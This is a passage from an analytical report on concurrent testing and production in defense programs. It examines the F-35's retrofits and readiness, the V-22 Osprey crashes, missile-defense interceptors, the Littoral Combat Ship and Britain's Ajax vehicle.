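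The GAO figures therefore support learning about the technology and the design early, but they don't show how much of the operational testing should come before production. GAO also doesn't object to every kind of overlap. In a 2026 presentation, it described leading companies as working in short, often overlapping cycles of design, testing and delivery.

### What a comparison of programs cannot show

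None of these studies compares a program with the same weapon bought without overlap. Analysts instead compare each program with its own plan, and an ambitious plan is harder to meet. For example, suppose two programs build identical missiles. The first plans to finish testing before production and to take eight years, and it does. The second overlaps testing and production, plans to take five years, and takes seven. By Glass's measure, the first program is on time and the second is 40 percent late, but troops get the second missile a year sooner.

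The alternative plan that Glass proposed for highly concurrent programs would be a rough substitute for a twin program. Congress had already required something similar when it let the Pentagon sign more multiyear contracts. It asked for an estimate of what each program would cost without a multiyear contract. But an estimate is easier to manipulate than a real comparison.

Officials also don't choose overlap at random. They may use it for urgent programs, which get money and attention that help them succeed, or for ambitious ones that would have run over budget anyway. If they follow the Defense Science Board's advice, they will use it mainly where the technical risk is low. Good results would then show that officials had picked suitable programs, and the same overlap could work badly in a harder program. An analyst could adjust for urgency and risk, but a sample of 14 or 27 programs is too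 small for many adjustments.

Budgets can also distort the comparison. *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015), a Pentagon review, describes work by the Institute for Defense Analyses on programs that set their cost baselines when money was tight. Their unit costs grew by about 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for other programs. That is a threefold difference, compared with about a twofold difference in cost growth between Glass's high and low groups. According to the review, the cause was not yet known. One possibility is that program offices promise low prices when they have to compete for funds.

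The comparisons mostly leave out canceled programs. Glass included only weapons that reached the troops, which excluded the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, one of the failures that had prompted the study. Leaving out such failures makes concurrency look better than it was. There may also be a bias in the other direction, and nobody has worked out which is larger. When a program tests first, officials can cancel a bad design before production, so it never enters the sample. A bad design already in production is harder to cancel, so it stays in the sample and makes concurrent programs look worse on average.

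Analysts can disagree about cost growth even for a single weapon. Dews and colleagues found that the UH-60 helicopter was the only program to have passed its production decision with costs below plan, but Glass's table lists its unit cost at 232 percent of baseline. Both figures could be correct, since Dews's team at RAND used constant dollars and reports from March 1978, while Glass used current dollars and wrote ten years later.

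Delays are also hard to measure, because each program declares its own initial operational capability. GAO found that some programs had done so after completing only part of their initial operational testing, or none of it. A concurrent program can therefore appear to be on time while its users are still waiting for equipment that works. Glass assumed that programs had not changed their definitions of the milestone along the way, because Pentagon officials said such changes were rare.

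A larger study would help with some of these problems, but the data have become harder to get. Glass relied on the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress, which divided each program's cost changes by cause. Since 2022 those reports have not given the causes, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2023), and GAO's auditors had to examine the cost changes of 32 programs themselves. GAO has also changed the practices it tracks. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) scores programs on newer practices, such as starting with a minimum viable product, and the tables do not compare those scores with later cost growth.

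## The F-35 as the best-documented case

The history of a single program can show how overlap leads to repair costs, which a comparison of a few dozen programs can't. The F-35 Lightning II is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions: one for ordinary runways, one for the Marine Corps that can land vertically, and one for Navy aircraft carriers. It is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon. GAO has examined it since 2001, and for several years the Pentagon also sent Congress an annual estimate of what concurrency cost. These records show what happens when overlap goes wrong, but they are little help in estimating how often it does, because the F-35 was unusually ambitious.

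### The bet on simulation

The program entered full-scale development in October 2001, when planners thought that computers had made flight testing much less risky. They expected simulations so accurate that test pilots would mostly confirm what engineers already knew. Australian Aviation's *Too Much Too Soon?* quotes an internal Pentagon review that later described this reasoning. Officials expected the new tools to produce a more mature design than earlier fighters had at the same stage. They accepted the financial risk of early production because they thought the first jets would need only modest rework.

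If they had been right, overlap would have made sense. According to FlightGlobal, Lockheed's workers were to move straight from building test aircraft to building production aircraft, and then raise output steeply every year.

GAO never accepted the premise. In 2001 it warned that critical technologies were immature and advised the Pentagon to delay the start of development. In 2006 it pointed out that production would begin with less than 1 percent of testing complete. In 2007 it recommended buying no more than 24 aircraft a year until the F-35 had demonstrated its basic flying qualities. The Pentagon took none of this advice and said the risks were acceptable. But the F-35 was the first combat aircraft designed with the new tools, so officials had no earlier results to check their confidence against, which was a good reason to start with a small order.

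### How far purchases ran ahead of the tests

The first F-35 flew in December 2006, and purchases began in the same fiscal year. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) compares the purchases with progress in developmental flight testing, using planned figures from 2013 onward.

| Fiscal year | Aircraft bought, running total | Cost, running total (billions of dollars) | Flight tests complete at start of year |
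|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | 0.8 | under 1% |
| 2009 | 28 | 7.1 | under 1% |
| 2010 | 58 | 14.3 | 1% |
| 2011 | 90 | 21.3 | 5% |
| 2012 | 121 | 27.6 | 17% |
| 2013 | 150 | 33.8 | 32% |
| 2015 | 223 | 47.9 | 72% |
| 2017 | 365 | 69.0 | 100% |

The percentages make the program look further along than it was, because the easiest tests came first. By the end of 2011 pilots had mostly shown that the aircraft was airworthy and handled acceptably. They had not yet tried harder tasks, such as flying at low altitude or using the weapons together with the sensors. Engineers had verified only 4 percent of the requirements for the mission systems, the electronics that make the F-35 useful in combat. Flight tests of a complete aircraft would start in 2015 at the earliest, by which time the Pentagon planned to have bought more than 200 F-35s.

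Testing was keeping up with its new schedule at this point. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, put testing progress at about 34 percent in November 2012, close to what GAO's table implies. The plan itself created the gap between buying and testing, and the original plan was far more aggressive. In 2002 the Pentagon expected to buy 1,591 aircraft by 2017.

### What the tests found

In November 2010, a bulkhead, one of the main structural frames, cracked in a Marine Corps F-35 undergoing durability tests, which imitate years of flying by repeatedly loading the airframe. The bulkhead had lasted 1,500 hours, and the F-35 is supposed to last 8,000. Ten months later, a wing part cracked in the Air Force version. All 63 aircraft in the first four production lots needed that part modified, and program officials said the Air Force's jets must have the modification before they reached 574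 flight hours.

The F-35 also had faults unrelated to metal fatigue. The hook on the carrier version failed to catch the cable in ground tests. The pilot's helmet displays flight and targeting information on its visor, but the image shook and lagged noticeably. The program began developing a second, less capable helmet as a backup, at a cost of more than $80 million.

Vice Admiral David Venlet, who ran the program, called the overlap "a miscalculation". Units had to return new jets within a year of receiving them so that a depot could open them up and strengthen the structure. Breaking Defense's *Concurrency's Costs* reports that in December 2013 the program office was arranging retrofits for 12 jets from the second lot, contracted in 2008, while the factory was already working on the seventh lot.

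In the autumn of 2011 the Pentagon asked five acquisition experts to judge how risky the overlap had become. They spent two weeks reviewing existing assessments, and their "Quick Look Review" of November 29 soon leaked. Gertler (2012) reported to Congress in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* that the review listed 13 current or likely problems that together undermined confidence in the design's stability. The review also found "no fundamental design risks". The panel's main objection was that new faults were still emerging in the F-35 as fast as they had in earlier fighters at an early stage of development, although the case for producing it so soon depended on a more mature design.

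The panel recommended holding orders at 30 a year, excluding foreign sales, until Lockheed could show that the design was mature. Lockheed replied that a freeze would make the factory less efficient and force the services to fly their old fighters for longer.

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, was harsher than the panel. In February 2012 he said that putting the F-35 into production years before its first test flight had been "acquisition malpractice". In fact, the first F-35 flew shortly before production began, although the Navy's version did not fly until 2010. Kendall explained that officials had trusted their models and simulations and so expected flight tests to reveal few problems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he also called the F-35 "probably an extreme example" and saw no reason to stop building it at a reasonable rate.

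The Pentagon had already begun to slow its purchases. It removed 122 aircraft from its near-term plans in 2010, another 124 in 2011 and 179 in the budget it presented in early 2012. As a result, purchases stayed close to the panel's figure of 30 a year from 2012 to 2014. The slowdown limited the number of jets that would need retrofits, but it also meant squadrons would get their aircraft years later than promised.

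### What the overlap cost, and who paid

GAO put the government's retrofit costs for the first four lots at $373 million, or about $6 million per aircraft. The contracts for those lots also ran about $1 billion over their original price, and the government's share of the overrun was $672 million, or another $11 million per aircraft. Some of that $672 million was a cost of concurrency, because design changes from testing kept disrupting the production line. But parts shortages and poor quality control also contributed to the overruns, so adding the full amount to the retrofit costs, as critics often do, probably overstates the cost of concurrency.

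The size of the final retrofit bill was still unknown in 2011. FlightGlobal estimated it at between $440 million and $5.4 billion, depending on the cost per aircraft and the number of jets that would need changes. A Senate report had put the cost of concurrency on an earlier stealth fighter, the F-22, at $10 million per aircraft, while Lockheed said it was closer to $5 million. Lockheed expected the F-35's hardware to be settled after the fifth production lot, so that only 88 jets would need the full set of changes, but the Quick Look panel thought that every jet delivered during flight testing might need them.

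Later official estimates were between these extremes. James Drew reported in FlightGlobal that they fell from $2.57 billion in September 2012 to $1.75 billion in May 2013 and then to $1.69 billion, of which $1.19 billion was for known faults and the rest was a forecast. The next estimate was $1.76 billion, according to Inside Defense. These figures cover only American aircraft, and only up to the end of development.

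Under the first four contracts, the government paid for retrofits. While negotiating the fifth lot, the government and Lockheed argued for months about who should pay, and in December 2011 they agreed to split the cost of known concurrency changes equally. If tests revealed a new fault, they would add the fix to the contract and renegotiate the target cost, but Lockheed would earn no profit on the fix. They continued to share costs in a similar way through the eighth lot.

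The clause gave Lockheed a reason to keep retrofits cheap, and a flaw could no longer bring the company more profitable work. But the clause was strictest about faults that both sides already knew of. The main danger of concurrency is faults nobody has found yet, and the government could still have to pay most of the cost of fixing those.

The retrofits also competed with new aircraft for money. Officials bought fewer jets in the fifth lot partly to pay for overruns and repairs on earlier ones. POGO's *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans?* reported that in 2017 the program's new head, Vice Admiral Mat Winter, was considering the reverse, leaving 108 early jets without the full combat upgrade because its cost threatened the Air Force's plans to buy more. POGO's *F-35 Program Office Finally Responds to Concurrency Orphan Report* added that the early aircraft needed more than 200 modifications.

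### The defenders' half of one percent

The Lexington Institute has defended the program in a commentary, calling concurrency a "big plus" for the F-35. The institute argues that fixing concurrency faults would cost less than half of 1 percent of the program's acquisition cost, and that concurrency brought the F-35 into the field a decade sooner than a sequential program would have. The institute's donors have included Lockheed Martin, but its cost arithmetic is correct. The official estimate of $1.76 billion for the fixes is about 0.44 percent of the $396 billion that the Pentagon expected in 2012 to spend on developing and buying the F-35.

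That total covers more than 2,400 aircraft, most of which the factory would build after flight testing had ended. It is fairer to compare the retrofits with the $69 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on jets during the tests. They come to about 2.6 percent of that, which is still a modest share. If retrofits were the only cost of overlap, the defenders would have a strong case.

The retrofit bill was also modest partly because the Pentagon had abandoned its original plan and slowed purchases, despite Lockheed's opposition. If it had bought the planned 1,591 aircraft by 2017 while the tests slipped as they did, retrofitting the additional 1,226 jets at $5 million each would have cost about $6 billion more. That figure might have been lower, since later jets need fewer changes.

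The half of 1 percent also leaves out most of the other costs:

- **Delay.** Lockheed had expected to deliver 31 production jets by the end of 2011 and delivered nine, each more than a year late. Gertler reports that the Air Force planned to extend the lives of more than 300 F-16s to fill the gap, and that the Marine Corps bought 74 retired British Harriers for spare parts.
- **Training and idle aircraft.** Immature jets held up pilot training, and a jet in a depot for structural work isn't available to anyone.
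- **Faults that remain.** GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that Lockheed had delivered every production lot with approved departures from the contract's specifications. Of 830 distinct departures, 475 were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. Program officials attributed them largely to concurrency. They said that most were low risk but could not produce data to support this.

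Extra engine wear may be a much larger cost of concurrency. In 2008, a year after production started, Lockheed discovered that the aircraft's cooling system would need more air from the engine than planned. It asked for a change to the engine in 2013, but officials decided that the design was too far along. The engine has worked harder than intended ever since, and the program office puts the cost of the extra wear at $38 billion over the life of the fleet, more than 20 times the retrofit estimate. It is unclear how much of this is due to concurrency. Changing the engine might have been easier with no jets in production, but officials cited the completed engine design and its tests, which a sequential program would also have had to redo.

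The claim of a decade saved has some basis, but the gain in usable aircraft was considerably less. Lockheed delivered the first production jets in 2011, and if the factory had waited for flight testing to end in 2017, it might not have delivered any until about 2020. But the 2011 jets weren't ready for combat. The Marine Corps declared its first squadron combat-ready in 2015, and the Air Force followed in 2016. GAO's 2007 proposal offered a middle course between the Pentagon's plan and building nothing until testing ended. Under it, the first squadrons could have trained on a small number of jets while the tests continued.

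After flight testing, the F-35 still had to complete the operational testing required before full-rate production. That testing needed a simulator to reproduce threats too difficult to stage in the air, and the simulator was years late. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) noted that the factory was already building more than 125 aircraft a year while officially still in low-rate production. The Pentagon completed the last phase of the original development program in March 2024, more than ten years behind schedule.

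### The same overlap in software

By then a second round of overlap had begun. The Pentagon is modernizing the F-35 through Block 4, a package of new weapons, sensors and other improvements. Many of these need more computing power than the older jets have, so Lockheed developed Technology Refresh 3, a $1.9 billion set of new processors, memory and software. The factory began installing the new computers before the software worked.

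The new processor was immature, and its supplier delivered it late and with defects. The software was unstable on the ground and in the air. It caused problems with the radar and cockpit displays, and test pilots found that it did not always start. The services refused to accept jets in this condition, and deliveries stopped for about a year from the summer of 2023. Losey warned in *New in 2024* (2023) that the halt could disrupt the Air Force's plans for its units around the world.

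Lockheed kept building jets and parking them on its property. Officials worried that a single accident or storm there might damage many of the more than 100 expensive aircraft. In July 2024 they began accepting jets that were not ready for combat, for use in training. General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, warned, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over" (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*).

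The Pentagon withheld about $5 million of the price of each such jet. It had accepted 36 by mid-September 2024 (Losey, 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*) and 174 by May 2025. At $5 million each, the withheld money for 174 jets comes to about $870 million, which the Pentagon is to release in parts as Lockheed meets conditions such as showing that the weapons work. Withholding money gave the government more leverage than it had over the first four lots, but the government still had well over a hundred fighters that couldn't go to war. In 2025 program officials expected the first fully combat-capable deliveries in 2026, three years late.

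Concurrency caused problems even in the F-35's software, although installing a corrected version costs little. The correction took years to write, and part of the trouble was in the hardware. Older jets can't download the improvements until they get new computers. In 2025 officials told GAO that they had no plan to give future Block 4 capabilities to jets with the old computers. A Navy depot has since installed new computers in two Marine Corps jets, which it delivered in May 2026, and expected to finish a third in July, according to Satam (2026), in *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*. Those jets may now be able to take Block 4 improvements, but each one had to spend time in a depot.

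Block 4 has also had delays and rising costs. In 2018 the program promised 66 new capabilities by 2026. Its estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, and officials now plan to deliver only some of the capabilities, by 2031 at the earliest. They have postponed others that need a better engine and dropped some that the services no longer want. Dropping them may be sensible, but the cost and schedule of the smaller package can't be compared directly with the original promise.

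### Paying for late aircraft

Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. The Pentagon had tried to prevent delays with incentive fees, which are paid on top of the contractor's normal profit, but one contract let Lockheed earn part of the fee for on-time delivery even when a jet was up to 60 days late.

For a later group of jets, officials realized that the new computers would cost Lockheed nearly all of its fees for on-time delivery, so they changed the contract and used the money to help fix the causes of the delay. More than $100 million went to Lockheed for better software laboratories, and more than $100 million for repairs, hardware and test equipment. The laboratories may well have been worthwhile, but a contractor that expects to recover lost fees in another form has less reason to deliver on time.

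All 123 F-35 engines that Pratt & Whitney delivered in 2024 were late. The company still earned between 37 and 78 percent of the available fees on three recent lots because the contract also rewarded quality and quick assembly, and these bonuses outweighed the penalties for late delivery.

### A larger fleet with fewer jets ready

The consequences now show up in readiness, which GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) measures in two ways. The mission capable rate is the share of time a unit's jets can fly at least one of their assigned missions, and the full mission capable rate is the share of time they can fly all of them.

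| Fiscal year | US F-35s | Mission capable | Full mission capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 450 | 67% | 38% |
| 2025 | more than 800 | 44% | 25% |

If these rates applied to the whole fleet, the number of jets able to fly at least one mission at a given moment would have risen only from about 300 to about 350, while the fleet grew by more than three quarters. The real numbers are lower because the rates exclude aircraft not with their units.

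Concurrency explains only part of the decline. Air Force officials attributed the drop in 2025 partly to the new jets that arrived without working combat software, but also to scarce parts and corrosion. The program office blames years of spending on new aircraft at the expense of spare parts and repair depots. It also points out that continuous development has left several configurations in service, each needing its own parts and maintenance procedures. No retrofit estimate includes the cost of supporting several configurations, which continues as long as more than one remains in service.

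The program office estimates that repairing the support system will cost another $13.7 billion through 2031. The goal is to have 80 percent of the jets mission capable and 65 percent fully mission capable by 2030. Money alone may not be enough, since an audit found that the Pentagon had paid Lockheed $1.7 billion despite the fleet's poor readiness (Stassis, 2025, *Lockheed still paid $1.7 billion despite poor readiness rate of F-35s*).

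None of this means the F-35 is a bad fighter. In a statement to Defense News, also carried by Air Force Times (2025), Lockheed called it "combat proven" and said it offers the most advanced technology. The Pentagon evidently still wants the jet. In October 2026 it agreed with Lockheed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more, according to *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (Scanlon, 2026). The framework, which is subject to approval and funding by Congress, also includes ten years of modification kits.

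## Programs where early fielding harmed people or left weapons unproven

Concurrency in the F-35 mostly added expense and delay. Other programs killed or injured people, or left commanders relying on weapons that nobody had shown to work. One way to judge whether concurrency was to blame is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the buyer had finished testing before producing or fielding the weapon. If so, the main cause was something else, such as a bad requirement, weak management or an ignored warning. This test is fairer than blaming concurrency for everything that went wrong, as critics often do.

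Early fielding is too common to explain the worst outcomes by itself. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2017) found that nearly half of the Pentagon's 78 major programs had fielded a first capability, or planned to, before operational testing had fully demonstrated it.

The DIVAD anti-aircraft gun and the B-1B bomber helped turn Congress against overlap in the 1980s, but overlap wasn't to blame for all of their problems. Tests of the DIVAD raised doubts about its effectiveness, especially at long range. Overlap didn't make the gun ineffective, but it is why the Army had already bought 146 of them when the Pentagon canceled the program. Overlap's role in the B-1B's problems is less clear. The Air Force got its bombers early, but their worst problems were in the radar-jamming electronics they needed to get past Soviet defenses. Glass says only that overlap might have contributed.

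### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its two wingtip rotors forward to fly like an airplane. Bell and Boeing developed it mainly for the Marine Corps, whose transport helicopters dated from the 1960s. Prototypes had flown since 1989, but the redesigned production version began flight tests only in February 1997. The Pentagon approved low-rate production two months later.

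Testing fell behind schedule immediately, and managers cut tests to catch up. One group of tests covered how the aircraft handled at various weights, speeds and rates of descent. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) reports that the program cut this group from 103 test conditions to 49, and that pilots flew only 33 of those. The 16 they skipped involved heavily loaded aircraft at low speeds.

Those tests would have explored a danger called vortex ring state. If a helicopter descends quickly with little forward speed, its rotor can lose lift in the air it has disturbed, and adding power makes this worse. An ordinary helicopter then usually drops and lands hard. On a V-22, one rotor can lose lift before the other, which rolls the aircraft over.

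To keep pilots out of danger, the Navy set a limit of 800 feet per minute on descents below 40 knots. Test pilots checked ten points below that speed. Seven were beyond the descent limit, and the fastest descent was 1,700 feet per minute. The Navy stopped testing there because the operational testers said they could work within the limit. That decision was less reckless than it now sounds, because the Pentagon's test office noted that other military helicopter programs had also left this region unexplored and told pilots to avoid it.

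On the night of April 8, 2000, two V-22s were approaching an airfield at Marana, Arizona, during operational testing. The second was flying at about 40 knots and descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute when it rolled over and crashed. All 19 Marines aboard died, 15 of them passengers. Test pilots later deliberately entered vortex ring state at a safe height and found that they had less warning of it in the V-22 than in most helicopters.

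The first inquiry blamed "human factors", which included mistakes by the crew of the lead aircraft, Graham Warwick reported. In its news release, the Marine Corps put most of the blame on the two dead pilots, Lieutenant Colonel John Brow and Major Brooks Gruber. In 2016 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work accepted that they were not solely responsible, according to The Hill's *The 13-year wait for 2 widows and a congressman*. In his letter, Work also cited deficiencies in the aircraft's development, engineering and safety programs, as quoted in Alert 5's *Robert Work agreed that V-22 pilots were incorrectly blamed for crash*.

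The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which the secretary of defense appointed in December 2000, described some of those deficiencies. Safety analysts had recorded the hazard in 1995 and rated it potentially catastrophic but unlikely. They did not foresee the roll and listed training as the only precaution. The flight manual gave the 800-foot limit, but in the wrong section. Naval pilots call the phenomenon "power settling" and use "settling with power" for a different problem, while Army pilots use the two terms the other way round. The engineer who wrote the warning had trained in the Army. The panel suggested that poor communication might have been the root cause.

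The misplaced warning had nothing to do with concurrency, but the skipped tests mattered too. The Navy's own evaluation, which GAO quoted, found that the manual didn't warn pilots adequately because the descent tests were incomplete. The flight simulator also didn't reproduce the loss of control.

The Marines died in a test, before any ordinary squadron was flying the V-22 on missions, so early fielding did not cause their deaths. A program with no aircraft in production could also have cut its tests to save time and money. But production added to the pressure to finish testing, because the Navy was due to decide on full-rate production that December and needed a completed operational test first. The clearest mistake was putting passengers aboard before developmental testing had shown which flight conditions were dangerous.

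The V-22 program also obtained permission to start operational testing with known shortcomings, and requested 21 waivers. The aircraft wasn't cleared to fly in icing conditions or to practice air combat maneuvers. Officials had lengthened the permitted takeoff run on land from 500 feet to 3,000. GAO blamed incentives across the Pentagon, where managers put off difficult tests because a program could lose its funding if it failed one. Marine Corps Times' *The long lonely battle to vindicate two dishonored military pioneers* (2016) quotes a member of the test team named Schafer, who described the aircraft as "under-cooked" and said the team's job was to test it and "deliver a favorable report".

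A second crash, on December 11, 2000, is better evidence against early fielding. It killed four Marines on a training flight in North Carolina, in a low-rate production aircraft from the first operational squadron. A hydraulic line failed where an electric wire had rubbed against it, in a place mechanics couldn't inspect. The manual's procedure for such a failure was to reset the flight controls, but repeated resets triggered a software fault, and the crew lost control.

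The software fault had escaped notice for more than four years of laboratory tests and flights, so a few more months of testing might not have revealed it. A similar hydraulic failure had occurred on a test aircraft that February, but the pilot landed immediately and had no time to press reset. The hydraulics, however, were already known to be unreliable. The panel judged the V-22 clearly not reliable enough for operational units and warned that pushing it into routine service could kill more people. If the Marines had waited for better hydraulics, the squadron would probably not have been flying that night.

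The panel also compared the V-22's accident rate with those of earlier aircraft before they entered service. The V-22 had three major accidents in 3,883 flight hours, while the F-14A fighter had three in 3,813. By that measure the V-22 was not unusually dangerous for a new aircraft, although more people died in its accidents because it carried passengers.

The panel advised keeping the program but cutting production to the minimum, partly to limit the number of aircraft that would need retrofits. When the V-22 returned to flight in May 2002, the first priority was to test rapid descents. DOT&E reported that each block of testing now had to wait until the necessary earlier tests were complete. According to its *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft*, the office found the aircraft effective and suitable in September 2005, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that month.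 The decision came nearly five years later than originally scheduled.

GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted four fatal V-22 accidents since 2022, with 20 deaths. It also found 28 serious or medium safety risks that officials had identified but not resolved, half of them for about nine years or more. Newsday reported that a Navy review found that risk had been growing "since initial fielding" and that the program office had been slow to make fixes. These accidents happened long after the V-22 passed its operational tests, so the failure to fix known risks is a bigger concern now than the overlap of the 1990s.

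### Homeland missile defense

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is designed to protect the United States from a small number of long-range missiles, such as those North Korea might launch. A rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where the vehicle destroys the incoming warhead by steering itself into it. On December 11, 2002, an interceptor malfunctioned shortly after launch, which brought the system's test record to five hits and three misses, according to Boese's *Latest Ground-Based Missile Defense Test Fails*. Five days later, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to deploy a first version by 2004.

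The Missile Defense Agency met the deadline by developing, testing and producing the system at the same time. It placed the first interceptors in silos in Alaska in 2004, before that configuration had been flight-tested successfully. The interceptors did not hit a target in a test until 2006. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) quotes the agency's director telling Congress in 2011 that the fielded interceptors were "more akin to prototypes than production representative missiles".

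In 2004 the agency also approved production of a newer kill vehicle, the CE-II, before it had finished developing the first. Engineers mainly wanted to replace obsolete parts, but the changes affected the kill vehicle's performance. It missed its target in January 2010 because a worker had left out a small locking wire. It missed again that December because its guidance unit had a design fault that ground tests could not reproduce. By the time the agency stopped production, it had received 12 of the new interceptors, though none had hit a target.

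GAO reported that the cost of proving the CE-II in flight had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion.

| Item | Cost (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| First intercept test, January 2010 (missed) | 236 |
| Second intercept test, December 2010 (missed) | 240 |
| Flight of the redesigned kill vehicle without a target | 141 |
| Third intercept test | 269 |
| Investigation of the failures | 91 |

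Concurrency caused only part of this increase. If the agency had waited to start production and then failed the same two tests, it would still have had to pay for an investigation and more flights. Concurrency added the cost of stopping the production line, for which GAO gave no total, and the cost of retrofits. Officials expected the retrofits to cost $18 million for each of the ten remaining interceptors, or $180 million in all, which is less than the cost of one failed test.

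Haste may also have contributed to the missing wire. In an internal briefing in 2008, the agency acknowledged that fielding the system during development had led to very risky decisions. Engineers had concentrated on making the first kill vehicle work and neglected how to manufacture it. As a result, production was poorly controlled and the design changed almost continuously. The first kill vehicles differed from one another, and the agency expected to spend $14 million to $24 million refurbishing each interceptor.

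The greater danger was that the interceptors would not work when needed. Commanders can fire several at one warhead. If four interceptors each have a 60 percent chance of hitting and their failures are independent, the chance that all four miss is under 3 percent. But a design fault like the one in the CE-II's guidance unit can affect every copy, so all four might miss for the same reason. Buying more interceptors before finding the fault gives much less protection than it would if their failures were independent.

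The agency had planned to restart production after the flight without a target. GAO recommended that it first prove the redesign by hitting a target. The CE-II did that on June 22, 2014, ten years after the decision to produce it. The Arms Control Association's *Troubled Missile System Hits Target* reported that the hit cleared the way for the Obama administration's plan to enlarge the system. The table gives the record of intercept tests through December 2023. It combines Boese's count with the total in Grego's *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (2014) and adds the three later tests.

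| Period | Intercept tests | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2002, before the order to deploy | 8 | 5 |
| 2003 to June 2014 | 9 | 4 |
| 2017 to 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Tests since 2014 have been more ambitious. In May 2017 an interceptor first hit a target representing an intercontinental missile. Philip Coyle, a former director of weapons testing at the Pentagon, objected that the target was slower than a North Korean missile aimed at Los Angeles would be, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anti-Missile System Destroys ICBM Target*. In March 2019 the Missile Defense Agency fired two interceptors at one such target and intercepted it, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. The December 2023 test used an upgraded booster against a shorter-range missile, according to Janes.

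Three hits in a row are encouraging, but an interceptor that hits only 60 percent of the time would do that about one time in five. The overall figure of 12 out of 20 isn't a reliable estimate of today's performance either, because it includes early prototypes and several designs. The fleet also has a mix of kill vehicles. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* lists 44 interceptors, 20 of which had the oldest type in 2019.

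Supporters of the early deployment can argue that a defense with some chance of working was better than none. A commission had warned in 1998 that the United States was underestimating the missile threat, and officials in 2002 couldn't know how soon North Korea would have a missile that could reach America. North Korea didn't flight-test an intercontinental missile until 2017, so the agency turned out to have time to prove its first interceptors before putting them in silos. Still, hurrying the first interceptors was more reasonable than hurrying the CE-II, because by then the country already had a basic defense and the CE-II mostly replaced aging parts.

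Once a production line is running, officials also find it hard to wait for test results. The agency's SM-3 Block IB, an interceptor launched from ships, failed its first flight test in September 2011. The agency still planned to buy 46 more the next year, even though investigators had not yet found the cause. GAO recommended that the agency wait for the investigators' report, but the Pentagon refused to make the purchases depend on it. The agency had already bought extra missiles of the previous model, partly to avoid a gap in production.

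The Pentagon is now developing a replacement for the homeland interceptors under a $17 billion contract with Lockheed Martin. It had aimed to field the new interceptor in 2028 but now plans a flight test in 2029. Lockheed opened a factory for it in June 2026, before the critical design review. Opening a factory need not commit the government to a large order, so the Pentagon can still avoid repeating the CE-II's history if it waits for the flight test before buying in quantity.

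### The Littoral Combat Ship

The US Navy wanted the Littoral Combat Ship to be small, fast and adaptable. Crews would fit it with one of three sets of equipment, called mission packages, for hunting mines, hunting submarines or fighting small boats. The Navy chose two hull designs, one from Lockheed Martin and one from Austal USA, and the first ship entered service in 2008. The Navy ordered ten more of each design in December 2010, before any of the mission packages had completed operational testing.

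Separating the ships from their equipment was supposed to reduce risk. If a sonar was late, the Navy could use the hull for something else and install the sonar when it was ready. The plan depended on the ship being useful without its equipment packages, but on its own it was lightly armed and could do little of what the Navy had bought it for.

The equipment took much longer than the ships. In 2016, the Navy canceled an underwater drone central to the mine-hunting package because the drone was too unreliable, and it did not declare a replacement package operational until 2023. It gave up on the submarine-hunting package in 2022, after it had bought all 35 ships.

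The Lockheed-designed ships also had a defect in the gearbox that combines the power of their diesel engines and gas turbines. In early 2021 the Navy stopped accepting new ships of this type until the manufacturer had a fix, and ships already in service needed retrofits.

The Navy retired seven of the ships between 2021 and 2023, although it had designed them to last 25 years. One of them, the *Sioux City*, served for less than five. The Navy said it retired the earliest ships because they differed from the later ones and would be expensive to upgrade. In a typical result of concurrency, the first units were so far from the final design that the Navy preferred to scrap them. The later retirements had more to do with the canceled submarine-hunting package and the faulty gearbox.

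Overlap led the Navy to buy so many ships without working equipment, but it didn't cause all the program's troubles. The Navy had insisted on a top speed of more than 40 knots, which required complicated engines and left less room for weapons and armor. It had also planned for a very small crew, which struggled to maintain the ship. If the Navy had tested one ship of each design for five years, it would still have had a fast ship with few weapons. But it would have found this out before ordering 20 more and could have changed the requirement.

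### Britain's Ajax armored vehicle

Ajax is a family of tracked armored vehicles that the British Army ordered mainly for reconnaissance. In 2014 the Ministry of Defence signed a contract with General Dynamics for 589 vehicles, at a firm price of about £5.5 billion. The company started manufacturing them before it had finished the demonstration phase, in which trials were supposed to show that the design met the Army's requirements.

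Soldiers in the trials complained of noise and vibration, and some had hearing problems, swollen joints or tinnitus. The Army halted the trials in November 2020, resumed them, and halted them again in June 2021. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending for Parliament, reported in 2022 that the ministry had paid £3.2 billion by December 2021 and had received 26 vehicles, which it was using for training. The company had already built more than 300 hulls, so any major design change would have meant reworking many of them.

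A firm price protected the ministry from some of the costs that the Pentagon bore on the F-35. General Dynamics had to pay for making the vehicle meet the contract, and the ministry withheld payments for more than two years. But the Army still lost time. It had no substitute ready, so it had to keep older vehicles in service or do without.

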